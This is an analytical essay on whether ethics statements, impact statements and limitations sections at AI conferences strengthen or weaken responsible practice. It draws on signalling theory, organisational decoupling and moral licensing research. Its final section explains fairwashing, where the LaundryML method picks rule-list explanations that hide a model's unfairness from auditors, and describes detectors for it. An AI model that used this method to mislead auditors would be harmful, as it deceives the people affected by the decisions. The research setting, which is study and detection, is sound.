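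Conferences can also add a note about ethics to a paper instead of setting conditions for its publication. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship whose authors had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites the browsers could reach. After long debate, the committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. The note alerted readers to the objection but didn't remedy the lack of consent.

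NAACL, a conference on language technology, also accepted seven papers subject to ethical conditions in 2021. Six were published, and the chairs rejected the other. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions required authors to clarify how they had treated human subjects, what their ethics boards had required, and whether they had followed websites' terms of service when collecting data. Authors couldn't meet these conditions through good phrasing alone, because they had to explain what they had done. But those who had behaved well from the start could meet them by changing only the text.

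### From a required section to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its 2021 chairs wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it. The chairs introduced the checklist, along with ethics guidelines and a larger ethics review.

The statements had also caused a quarrel, which Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, trace to two views of a researcher's job. Researchers they call atomists see their job as solving technical puzzles, and regard a compulsory ethics statement as an intrusion that slows the work down. Holists see themselves as stewards who have a duty to tell the public what their technical knowledge allows them to foresee. This difference helps explain why some authors could find the requirement insulting while others thought it was overdue.

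When the new rules made the statement voluntary in 2021, far fewer papers discussed societal impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. A year earlier, 90% had contained at least an attempt at one. The search could have missed some discussions, although a check of a dozen of the remaining papers found none. Authors also had to fit any discussion within the page limit in 2021, though NeurIPS allowed them an extra page for this and other new requirements. But the drop is too large for these factors to explain fully, and people evidently wrote much of the 2020 material because they had to.

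Liu and colleagues read 231 statements written by volunteers and found much the same habits. NeurIPS had asked for negative impacts, but 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, sometimes exclusively. Authors wrote about malicious users in 14% of the statements and about people applying a method where it didn't belong in 18%, both real risks in which someone else does the harm.

The guidelines included a question about how the harms could be reduced. Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) contained a proposal, and in five (2.2%) the authors had put one into practice. Those five are the closest to evidence that research changed, but their authors may have been planning the safeguards before they saw the checklist.

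The 2021 ethics review covered many more papers. Liu and colleagues found reviews of 50 papers in public, and report that another 215 rejected papers had reviews that remained private. NeurIPS accepted a small number of papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. (Liu and colleagues describe 2021 as the first year in which it could do so, which is hard to square with the four rejections of 2020.)

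From 2020 to 2021, the ethics review appeared to become about twenty times larger and much gentler. The comparison is a little unfair, because the advisers saw only papers with strong technical reviews in 2020 but commented on any flagged paper in 2021. Many of those flagged papers probably failed for technical reasons before anyone had to decide about the ethics. The chairs also intended the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", and it is harder to establish whether authors learned anything than whether they had to remove a dataset. Liu and colleagues note that, unless acceptance was conditional, papers were accepted without anyone verifying that their authors had followed the ethics reviewers' advice.

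The number of flagged papers later levelled off. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 474 submissions in 2022 (4.37%) and 502 in 2023 (3.77%), the year the conference adopted a Code of Ethics. The rate could have fallen because authors were more careful or because reviewers were less careful. A flag also didn't establish that a paper was unethical. In 2022 the categories ranged from discrimination and privacy to copyright and plagiarism, and NeurIPS needed a procedure for flagged papers that turned out to have no ethical problem.

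The checklist has lasted, and works from 2025 and 2026 still quote its guidance on social impact.

### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML still requires a separate impact statement, but it also supplies text that authors may use word for word. Its 2026 call for papers asks for a statement on the work's ethical aspects and future social consequences, placed at the end of the paper and outside the page limit. In the supplied text, authors state that their goal is to advance machine learning and that their work has "many potential societal consequences", "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In 2025, ICML offered the same text, apart from a missing "of", and made the statement optional for position papers.

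The text is meant for papers whose consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the statement will be visible if anyone later flags the paper.

With this option, authors can satisfy the requirement without writing a word of their own, so the presence of a statement is no evidence that they thought about the subject. In 2020, NeurIPS organisers did something similar when they gave authors of theoretical work the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", which some authors copied. ICML's version is more honest, because authors who use it acknowledge that there are consequences. It is also harder to contradict, because "we feel" makes it a statement of the authors' opinion about what needs saying, whereas a reviewer could refute the NeurIPS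 sentence by foreseeing a consequence.

There is a reasonable case for the sentence. For a proof about how fast an algorithm converges, it is probably accurate, and it spares the reader an invented paragraph about healthcare. Prunkl and colleagues warned in 2021 that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate, and ICML may have accepted that some boilerplate is inevitable and kept it short. The drawback is that authors who considered the question carefully end up with the same words as authors who pasted them in without thinking.

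No one seems to have published a count of how many authors use the sentence, although a text search of the published papers would produce one. A high count wouldn't prove neglect, since much machine learning work is general-purpose. It would be more useful to know how often the sentence appears in papers about hiring, policing or medicine.

ICML's 2026 rules, *Research Ethics*, require authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their methods, data or applications, and to explain their decisions. Authors needn't cover speculative uses of a general method. A paper on hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias, and authors who use datasets with copyrighted material should discuss this in the impact statement. ICML also lists practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, including most systems that infer emotions in workplaces.

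The invented mood model would be a good test of the rule, because the second speaker on each call is usually an employee at work. If the model also scores the employee's mood, its authors have something to highlight. They could still paste in the ready-made sentence. The rule depends heavily on reviewers, because that sentence would stand unless a reviewer or area chair noticed the omission and flagged the paper. An ethics committee would then comment on the paper. The committee can't reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

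Another change at ICML may make the effects of requiring impact statements easier to study. For papers accepted in 2026, the conference publishes the original submission along with the final version, the reviews and the authors' discussion with reviewers. Anyone can now compare the two versions and see whether criticism led to a better impact statement, a different experiment or neither.

### Limitations sections at ACL and EMNLP

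ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, require authors to include a section on the limitations of their work. Limitations overlap only partly with ethics, but this requirement is probably the best test of what happens when a conference makes a section compulsory and keeps it compulsory. According to *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026), the section was optional until EMNLP made it mandatory in 2022 and ACL in 2023. ACL Rolling Review, the ACL conferences' shared reviewing system, adopted the rule in December 2023, and it was still in force in 2025.

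Thaeprasit and colleagues analysed 16,067 of these sections, from papers published between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to label each passage with the type of limitation it described, and they revised the list of types themselves as new ones appeared. In a test on sections that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched one another's.

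Before the rule requiring a limitations section, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share reached 97.8% at the first conference to require the section and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers that the two conferences accepted under the rule, only 95 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

The median length of a limitations section at ACL fell from about 170 words in 2022, when the section was still voluntary, to 138 in 2023, and it has hardly changed since. This may not mean that anyone began to write less, because the people who volunteered probably had more to say than those who joined them under the rule. The average number of types of limitation in a section rose from 1.63 at ACL in 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP in 2025, with nearly all of the rise complete by 2023.

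Thaeprasit and colleagues describe this as a more concise and varied style, but authors could equally be listing more weaknesses and explaining each one less. The labels can't show which description is right, because "we tested only English" and "our findings may not generalise" could both be labelled as limits of scope, even though only the first gives a specific limit.

Limits of scope are now by far the most common kind of limitation. They appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and in more than 65% in 2025. Complaints about the method itself peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply, and the two trends crossed at almost exactly the time the rule came in. The rule may have led authors to choose the safest thing to admit, since no one can test every model in every language. But large language models transformed the field at the same time, and authors who could afford to test only the smaller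 ones had a new and real limitation to report. Thaeprasit and colleagues decline to say which explanation is right.

Many of these admissions are still useful. A sentence listing the languages or model sizes a team tested is more specific than most of what authors wrote for NeurIPS in 2020, perhaps because it is easier to write. Authors know what they did and didn't test, but to write an impact statement they have to predict what strangers will do.

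In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) met the requirement with a limitations section that stated no limitations. Typically, the authors presented a limitation as future work, for example by proposing to extend the work beyond two cases without saying that they had studied only two. More often, authors softened the limitations they admitted. When they followed a limitation with another kind of remark, it was about future work 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the passages came in random order. They also put strong results before a limitation more often than chance would predict, particularly when the limitation was that the method had performed badly. These differences are modest, and authors who mention future work may simply plan to do it.

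The sections also vary less between research areas than one might expect. Papers on human-centred language technology mentioned social and ethical risks almost six times as often as they would have if every area reported them at the same rate, but only 32 of the 1,160 combinations of research area and limitation differed reliably from the average. Thaeprasit and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole field reports its limitations in much the same way. That is plausible, though with so many comparisons their test would miss all but the largest differences.

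About 8% of the other remarks that followed a limitation described something the authors had already done about it, whether or not it had worked. Authors reported such steps most often for problems such as test questions leaking into a model's training data. This is evidence that some authors act on the weaknesses they report, but they might have done so without a mandatory section. Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "capture what is said rather than what is true". To learn more, someone would have to follow authors from one paper to the next and check whether those who admitted to testing only English later tested other languages.

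## How can stating a commitment weaken the practice it describes?

A reviewer who reads that a team "carefully considered the risks" usually can't see what the team did. The sentence is some evidence that the team considered them, but the more teams would write it without doing so, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose that 30% of the teams submitting to a conference are careful, meaning that they did what such a statement describes, and that the rest are careless. Call the careful share p, the chance that a careful team makes the statement a, and the chance that a careless one does b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a team is careful, given that it made the statement, is

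pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 30 of every 100 teams are careful, and 27 of those 30 make the statement. If 10% of the 70 careless teams also make it, a reader who sees the statement should be 79% confident (27 out of 34) that the team is careful. If 60% of the careless teams make it, her confidence should drop to 39% (27 out of 69). If the conference requires the statement from every team, her confidence should stay at 30%, where it was before she read the statement.

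Careful teams lose about half their credibility between the first case and the second, even though their work and wording are the same. Their credibility depends on the ratio of a to b, which falls from 9 to 1.5. If careless teams became more likely than careful ones to make the statement, readers should trust a team less for having made it.

The absence of a statement also becomes less informative. A team that makes no statement has about a 5% chance of being careful when b is 0.1, and about a 10% chance when b is 0.6. If a rule requires every team to make a statement, there are no such teams left.

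The content of statements can still be useful under a universal rule. The formula also applies to details, such as a specific harm and its cause, if a and b are the chances that careful and careless teams, respectively, would supply them. Nobody seems to have measured these chances for AI papers, and doing so would require knowing which teams had been careful. The numbers here are invented, so only the arithmetic is certain.

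### When words earn as much as work

Suppose the team behind the invented mood model could test whether the model misjudges callers with strong accents. Testing would take five days, and writing a statement about the team's commitment to fairness would take one. Full credit from reviewers and funders is worth eight days of work to the team. If they give full credit for the statement alone, the team gains seven days' worth of work by writing it without testing, two by doing both, and none by doing neither. A team that cares only about these gains will write the statement and skip the tests.

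Now suppose that readers ignored statements and gave credit only for published test results. The same team would gain 3 by testing and 0 by doing nothing, so it would test. The simplest way a stated commitment can weaken a practice is by giving authors an easier way to earn the credit that once rewarded the practice. This can happen even if nobody opposes the practice.

Readers can't fix this by giving all statements less credit, because careful teams lose as much credit as careless ones. If readers cut the credit to 4, a team that only makes the statement has a net gain of 3, and a team that also tests has a net loss of 2. Testing lowers a team's net result by 5 however much credit readers give, as long as they can't tell which teams tested.

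Checking can remove the incentive to make the statement without testing. Let q be the chance that someone checks, and F the penalty, in days of work, for a team found not to have tested. Making the statement without testing then gains 7 − qF days on average, so testing is worthwhile only if qF is at least 5. If someone checks one statement in ten, the penalty has to be at least 50 days. If the only penalty is losing the eight days of credit, someone has to check at least 62.5% of statements. Checking works less well if honest teams are sometimes penalized by mistake, because that reduces the gain from testing too.

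This model assumes that authors care only about credit and time. Real authors may also want to know whether their system works for people with strong accents, and a team that is happy to spend five days finding out will do so whatever readers reward. The incentive matters most to teams that are undecided or short of time, as most teams probably are before a conference deadline.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

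The team's statement is close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that requires nothing of the sender and that a careless sender can send as easily as a careful one. The statement does take a day to write, but that is true for careful and careless teams alike.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of strategic communication, in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender reveals only which of several ranges her information falls into, and the ranges get wider as her interests and the receiver's diverge. A team that knows its model misreads 23% of callers with strong accents might therefore write that performance "varies across speakers". A reader learns something true from this phrase, but less than the team could have told her. On this account, even a thoughtful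 author has a reason to be vague when her interests differ from the reader's.

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), cheap talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but it is no better than babbling when one's gain is always the other's loss. Authors are closer to the first case when they write for colleagues who plan to build on their model, and closer to the second when they write for a reviewer who may hold an admission against the paper.

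A costly signal is a message or act that a careless sender would find too expensive to imitate. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which employers can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. A later chapter, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, describes two groups for whom a year of education has different costs, in money and in effort. Suppose a year costs 1 for the first group and 3 for the second, and employers pay a premium of 8 to anyone with three years. Three years cost the first group 3, which is less than the premium, so its members enrol. They cost the second group 9, so its members don't. Employers can then tell the groups apart by their education, even if nobody learned anything useful at college.

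The signal works because it is harder for a careless team to send than for a careful one. A glossy ethics website may cost a lot, but a careless company can buy the same one. An independent audit is more promising. Suppose readers give the mood team its eight days of credit only if an outsider tests the model and publishes the results. Cooperating with the auditor takes two days for a team that has already done its own tests. For a team that hasn't, the scramble and likely embarrassment are as bad as losing ten days. After accounting for both its tests and the audit, the careful team comes out one day ahead, while the careless team ends up two days behind, so testing is worthwhile again.

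Faking most ethics statements carries some risk, but not enough to rule it out. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik observes that most theory assumes either that people can withhold information but can't lie, or that they can lie without penalty. He studies the cases in between. Writing "We take these concerns seriously" carries almost no risk because nobody could show it was false. "We tested the model on 400 callers from Glasgow" is riskier to fake, since a co-author would know if it were false and a reviewer could ask for the data.

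### Fluent statements on demand

A general statement of concern took little effort long before language models, and many NeurIPS authors spent less than an hour on theirs in 2020. A paragraph about the risks of a particular method took more thought, so readers could treat its detail as a sign of care. Now anyone can paste a methods section into a language model and ask for a plausible harm, the people it would affect and a way to reduce it. This makes careless teams more likely to include the details that used to distinguish careful ones. The paragraph may still help a hospital decide whether to use the method, since a program can write an accurate warning, but readers learn much less from it about the authors.

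Some authors do even less. The "Impact Statement" section of the preprint *Tool-Genesis* (2026) contains a conference's instructions for writing one, including the ready-made sentence, still in quotation marks. This may be an oversight in a draft, and it isn't evidence of how the team treated the risks of its work.

Language models now help to write a large share of scientific papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) studied about 1.2 million biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of such help. The estimate is based on comparing how often words that language models favour appeared with how often the trend from 2018 to 2022 would predict. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. Authors seem to use language models most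 where they explain what their work means.

*MELD* (2026) found a similar pattern when it applied a detector to 5.7 million sections of arXiv preprints. The detector flagged 4.1% of sections from 2023 and 25.4% of those from January to July 2026. Conclusion sections had changed most since 2022, and methods sections much less. The 2026 figure is lower than 89% partly because *MELD* counted individual sections, and only those that scored higher than 99% of older ones.

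Neither study measured impact statements separately or showed that authors had stopped thinking. *MELD* classed fewer than 2% of the flagged sections as written from scratch by a model, and most of the rest as polished or paraphrased. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a 2025 rate of 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% where most are, so probably much of the help is with language.

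Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that Computers and Society had the highest estimated share of machine-generated papers among ten areas of computer science, at 20.2%, compared with 7% for computer vision. About half of the papers in Computers and Society are reviews, surveys or position papers, which have high rates in most fields, so the difference may not mean that people who write about ethics are especially likely to use machine-generated text.

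The best evidence of what happens when a written signal takes almost no effort to produce comes from job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its users a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit too. Employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written, and they began to rely more on applicants' records on the site, which may be sensible but puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

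Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site. Before language models, tailoring a letter better by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the applicant would finish the job, but it stopped doing so after language models were adopted. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These two figures come from a model fitted to data from before the change, whereas the 52% was observed.

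In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without detectable help from a language model, but with a lower chance among papers written with it. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern. This resembles the case in which b exceeds a, where a good sign becomes a bad one. However, publication is a rough measure of quality, and complex prose differs from a claim about ethics.

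The closest direct evidence from AI research concerns declarations of authorship. In 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and required them to attest that they had complied. The chairs then ran a detector on the submissions, and it flagged every passage in 28.2% of them as containing AI-generated text. Having concluded that "relying on author declarations is insufficient", the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and requested evidence for another 123. Because every author had to attest, the chairs couldn't use the attestation to tell who had complied.

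The chairs' remedy follows the theory closely. Authors who wanted to appeal had to supply an online version history showing the paper before and after they used AI, which is far easier for people who wrote the paper themselves. The chairs also made false declarations riskier. They normally rejected a paper without appeal if the detector flagged at least 90% of it, but 50% was enough if its authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

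### Policies that never meet the work

In the incentive example, the same people write the statement and decide whether to run the tests. In a large organisation these are often different people, and the statement may have no effect on the work even if everyone means well. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), an influential account of this problem, argues that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. But rules written to satisfy outsiders may interfere with the work, so organisations keep the two separate, which is called decoupling. For example, an AI company could have an ethics board and a release schedule that never affect each other. The company would then have a reason to discourage close inspection, which might reveal that the two are unconnected.

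Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the policy but it has little connection with the goal. A company has the first gap if it requires a bias assessment that nobody does. It has the second if every team completes the assessment conscientiously but callers with strong accents fare no better. Bromley and Powell think the second kind is now more common and more consequential. They argue that it makes organisations more complex, keeps them in perpetual reform and diverts resources from their core goals. For example, a week spent documenting fairness leaves an engineer less time to test for it.

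Attempts to prevent ethics-washing could also lead teams to follow rules without achieving their purpose. A rule that every team must test the same five accents is easy to enforce, but it achieves little if a system's callers have other accents. A rule to test "whatever accents matter" fits more cases but would be hard for inspectors to enforce.

Companies can decouple policy from practice without planning to deceive anyone. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

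*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) reports decoupling in AI companies too. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and who described workplaces where policies, practices and outcomes were largely disconnected. They said that product launches came first, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the employees depended on.

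Interviews like these are good evidence of a gap between policy and practice, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the policy weakened the practice. A company with no ethics policy might have treated people just as badly. Showing that the policy made things worse would require evidence that it diverted time, attention or outside pressure that would otherwise have led to action.

### Doing the document

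The feminist scholar Sara Ahmed describes how writing a policy can take the place of acting on it. She interviewed people who worked on diversity in universities, including British ones that had to write race equality policies under a law passed in 2000. One of them told her, "You end up doing the document rather than doing the doing", which she used as the title of a 2007 article.

Ahmed starts from what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performatives, utterances that do something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism* (2006), she argues that when an institution declares its commitment to equality, the declaration often fails to bring about what it names. More controversially, she argues that the declaration can work by failing in this way, because people treat it as the action and less seems left to do.

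In one of her examples, an outside body rated a university's race equality document highly, and the head of the university took the rating as a sign that it was good at race equality. But the staff had shown that they were good at writing documents. The document was supposed to expose a problem, and the university's head was now treating its rating as evidence that there wasn't one. Anyone who then complains of racism has to challenge the university's good opinion of itself as well as prove the complaint.

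Stating a commitment can weaken the practice it describes in two ways. First, a small staff can spend its limited time on writing, though this probably matters little for a single AI paper, since authors seldom spend long on the statement. Second, people can come to believe that they have dealt with the matter, which is moral magic, and a few minutes of writing may be enough to create that belief.

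Ahmed's evidence comes mainly from people who tried to change universities from within. They were well placed to see what happened to a policy after its launch, but they may also have been quicker than others to notice failure. She doesn't compare universities that had such documents with similar ones that didn't, so her work shows that substitution happens but not how often. She also reports that some of these people found published commitments useful to cite when the institution did something else. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of research teams that write impact statements.

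### Words that come to exclude little

A commitment can also weaken while everyone keeps it, if its words come to mean less. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI models come with everything needed to rebuild them, including the training data and code, and that developers call only these models "open". Readers can then tell from the word alone which models can be rebuilt. If the developers of 60 other models start using the word because anyone can download the finished model, only a quarter of "open" models can be rebuilt. Those developers haven't lied, since their models are open in a sense, but the word no longer distinguishes the original 20 models from the rest.

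When Meta released its language model Llama 2 in 2023, it called the model open source but kept the training data to itself, and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many systems that developers called open source were "open weight" at best, meaning people could download the trained model but not see what had gone into it. The label has commercial value because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

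"Participatory" also covers a range of practices. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training images participate in the first sense, and people with a lasting say in what gets built participate in the third. A developer could call both projects participatory. The problem isn't limited to AI. In *Leader Communication About Crowdsourcing and Participative Management*, Westphal, Zhu and Kunapuli (2021) discuss their research on company leaders who talk about participation, published as "Seeking input when the train has left the station".

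"Safe" may have the most varied meanings of any of these words. A robotics engineer may use it to mean that a robot arm stops before it hits someone, and a chatbot developer to mean that the program won't explain how to make a bomb. The mood team could truthfully call its model safe because nobody can extract the callers' names from it, but a caller still wouldn't know what an insurer might do with her score. To make the claim informative, the team would have to say what the model is safe from, for whom and in what use.

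Broadening a word's meaning weakens it when each new meaning is another way to qualify, but strengthens it when each is a further requirement. Car safety, for example, once meant mainly protecting the people inside. It now also covers pedestrians, so "safe" is harder to earn because a manufacturer has to protect both. When a company announces a broader idea of safety, one useful test is whether anything it used to call safe would now fail.

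### Does feeling virtuous make people behave worse?

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing or saying something that feels virtuous. If it occurs, ethics statements would be harmful even if no one read them, because writing one would ease the author's conscience. Moral licensing is the most directly testable of these mechanisms, but the experimental evidence for it is weak.

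Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported the best-known early experiments in 2001. In one, participants who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, participants who had established that they weren't prejudiced spoke more freely even when their audience didn't know they had done so. This suggested that they had reassured themselves and weren't just relying on a good reputation.

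A small experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) comes closer to an ethics statement. Its 46 participants each wrote a short story about themselves using kind words such as "caring" and "generous", unkind words, or neutral ones, and could then give part of a small sum to charity. Those who used kind words gave about $1 on average, compared with $2.71 in the neutral group and $5.30 in the unkind group.

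In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate this line of work, with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people, and found no licensing effect in any attempt. They concluded that writing about one's good traits was unlikely to produce the effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that writing a virtuous paragraph makes authors careless, because writing about one's good traits is the version of the experiment closest to what authors do.

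Blanken and two colleagues then combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in a 2015 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than one from the control group about 59% of the time. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals tended not to publish weak results. The studies were also small, averaging about 80 people, when reliably detecting an effect of this size takes about 330.

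Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) re-examined the evidence for moral licensing with two methods that try to correct for missing studies. One gave an effect of about 0.18 and the other roughly zero. In 2020, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay published another failed replication, *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*.

A later meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments by Rotella and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement. The licensing effect was about 0.6 when someone observed the participants' good deed and less than 0.15 when nobody did. If that is right, licensing is mostly about reputation, and people who have just looked good to others can risk looking a little worse. This is closer to the earlier example about credit than to an explanation based on conscience, but it fits poorly with the experiment in which the audience knew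 nothing of the participants' credentials. Published ethics statements have an audience, so the finding leaves open the possibility that they have a licensing effect.

An organisation's good deeds might also make its employees feel entitled to behave worse. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired people online for a short job and told some of them that the firm would give to charity. These workers were more likely to shirk than the others. An AI company's public commitments could affect its engineers in the same way, but engineers have careers and colleagues to think about, unlike people doing a short job for an unknown employer.

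No one appears to have tested moral licensing on AI researchers. A conference could easily do so by asking a random half of its authors to write their impact statements before deciding whether to run an optional test for bias, and the other half to write theirs afterwards. If the first group ran fewer tests, licensing would be a plausible explanation. If it ran more, writing about the risks would have encouraged testing.

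## Can a fairness measure or a safety benchmark mislead in the same way?

Someone who distrusts sentences like "We take fairness seriously" might ask for a number instead. Suppose the team behind the invented mood model reports that it labels 12% of men and 12% of women as distressed. Unlike the sentence, this figure required a test, but it would be the same even if the model were right about most of the men and wrong about most of the women. If a reviewer sees the figure and asks nothing more about fairness, it has had the same effect as an ethics statement.

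Researchers have studied this problem most closely in explanations that make an unfair model look fair and in benchmarks that make a capable model look safe.

### How to make an unfair model look fair

A black-box model has internal logic that is secret or too complicated for people to follow. People can try to explain it by building a second, simpler model that gives nearly the same answers. The simpler model might be a rule list, a short series of if-then rules applied in order, with a default answer if none of them fits. A rule list for loans might approve anyone who earns more than $50,000, then refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and approve everyone else.

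The fidelity of a rule list is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the black box. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, requires a model to give favourable decisions at the same rate in two groups, and unfairness is the difference between their rates.

Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so its unfairness, measured as the difference in approval rates, is 0.20. The bank publishes a rule list to explain the model. The list would refuse 10 of the approved men and approve 10 of the refused women, but otherwise matches the model. It agrees with the model about 180 of the 200 applicants, a fidelity of 0.90, and it approves 40 men and 40 women, so its unfairness is 0. The explanation is reasonably accurate and shows no unfairness, but the model still makes the decisions and still refuses those 10 women.

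Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a program can find such explanations automatically. They imagined a company facing complaints from a group of customers, which they called the suing group, and wrote a program called LaundryML to answer them. It works as follows:

1. It records the black box's decision about each member of the suing group.
2. It searches for the rule list with the lowest cost, where cost = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length.
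3. It removes one of the conditions used in that list and searches again, which produces a different list.
4. It repeats this until it has, say, 50 lists, and the company picks the one that suits it best.

The error is the share of people about whom the list and the black box disagree, and λ penalizes long lists. The dishonesty comes from β, the weight given to looking fair. If β is 0, the program looks only for a short and accurate explanation. If β is 0.5 and we ignore length, a perfectly accurate explanation of the bank's model gets a penalty of 0.10, because it reproduces all the unfairness. The misleading list gets a penalty of 0.05, so the program selects it.

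Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 32,561 people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, and the second was to predict which of 6,167 offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. For each task, the team chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved the black box's unfairness. On the census data, the list's unfairness was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the black box, and its fidelity was 0.908. On the Florida data, the list's unfairness was 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the black box, but its fidelity was only 0.748.

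The team then ran an existing auditing tool on the census models. Gender was the second most important factor in the black box and the least important in the rule list.

The census result is more worrying than the Florida one. The Florida list gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the group, so someone might notice that the rules didn't lead to the decision she had received. For the census model, the team also used a version that explains one decision at a time. For each of 2,634 women whom the model had rejected, it found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model in her case and had no unfairness among people similar to her. Each explanation would look fine by itself, though the women might discover the trick by comparing them.

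These experiments show that fairwashing is possible, not that any company has done it.

### Catching a misleading explanation

The 2019 rule lists fitted people outside the suing group slightly less well. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), a follow-up by Aïvodji and three colleagues, found that fairwashed explanations could keep high fidelity for new groups and even for other black-box models, so an auditor can't rely on fidelity alone to expose them, even by testing them on new people.

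In *Washing The Unwashable* (NeurIPS 2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues looked instead at who the mistakes affect. An honest explanation should make similar mistakes about men and women, whereas the bank's list wrongly approves women and wrongly refuses men. Their detector compares the two patterns of mistakes and flags the explanation if they differ by more than a threshold. The auditor needs the complainants' data and decisions and the ability to query the explanation, but not access to the black box.

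How much unfairness a company can hide depends heavily on the detector's threshold. In one test on the Florida data, the black box had an unfairness of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could still escape detection with an explanation that showed no unfairness. With the threshold at 0.1, the fairest explanation that would escape detection had an unfairness of 0.107, about half the true figure.

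A very low threshold risks accusing honest companies, because honest explanations can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose the bank's explanation matches the model for 90% of approved applicants and 90% of refused ones, among both men and women. The explanation approves 50 men (45 the model approved and 5 it refused) and 34 women (27 the model approved and 7 it refused), so its unfairness is 0.16 instead of the model's 0.20, even though nobody has cheated. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that this understatement is unavoidable when the black box is unfair and the explanation is imperfect in the same way for both groups.

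Even a true explanation can mislead. A bank might refuse a woman a loan that it would have given her if she had earned $3,000 more, or if she had been a man. It could truthfully tell her about the $3,000 and not mention that her sex also affected the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this practice of choosing, from several valid explanations, one that avoids a sensitive attribute.

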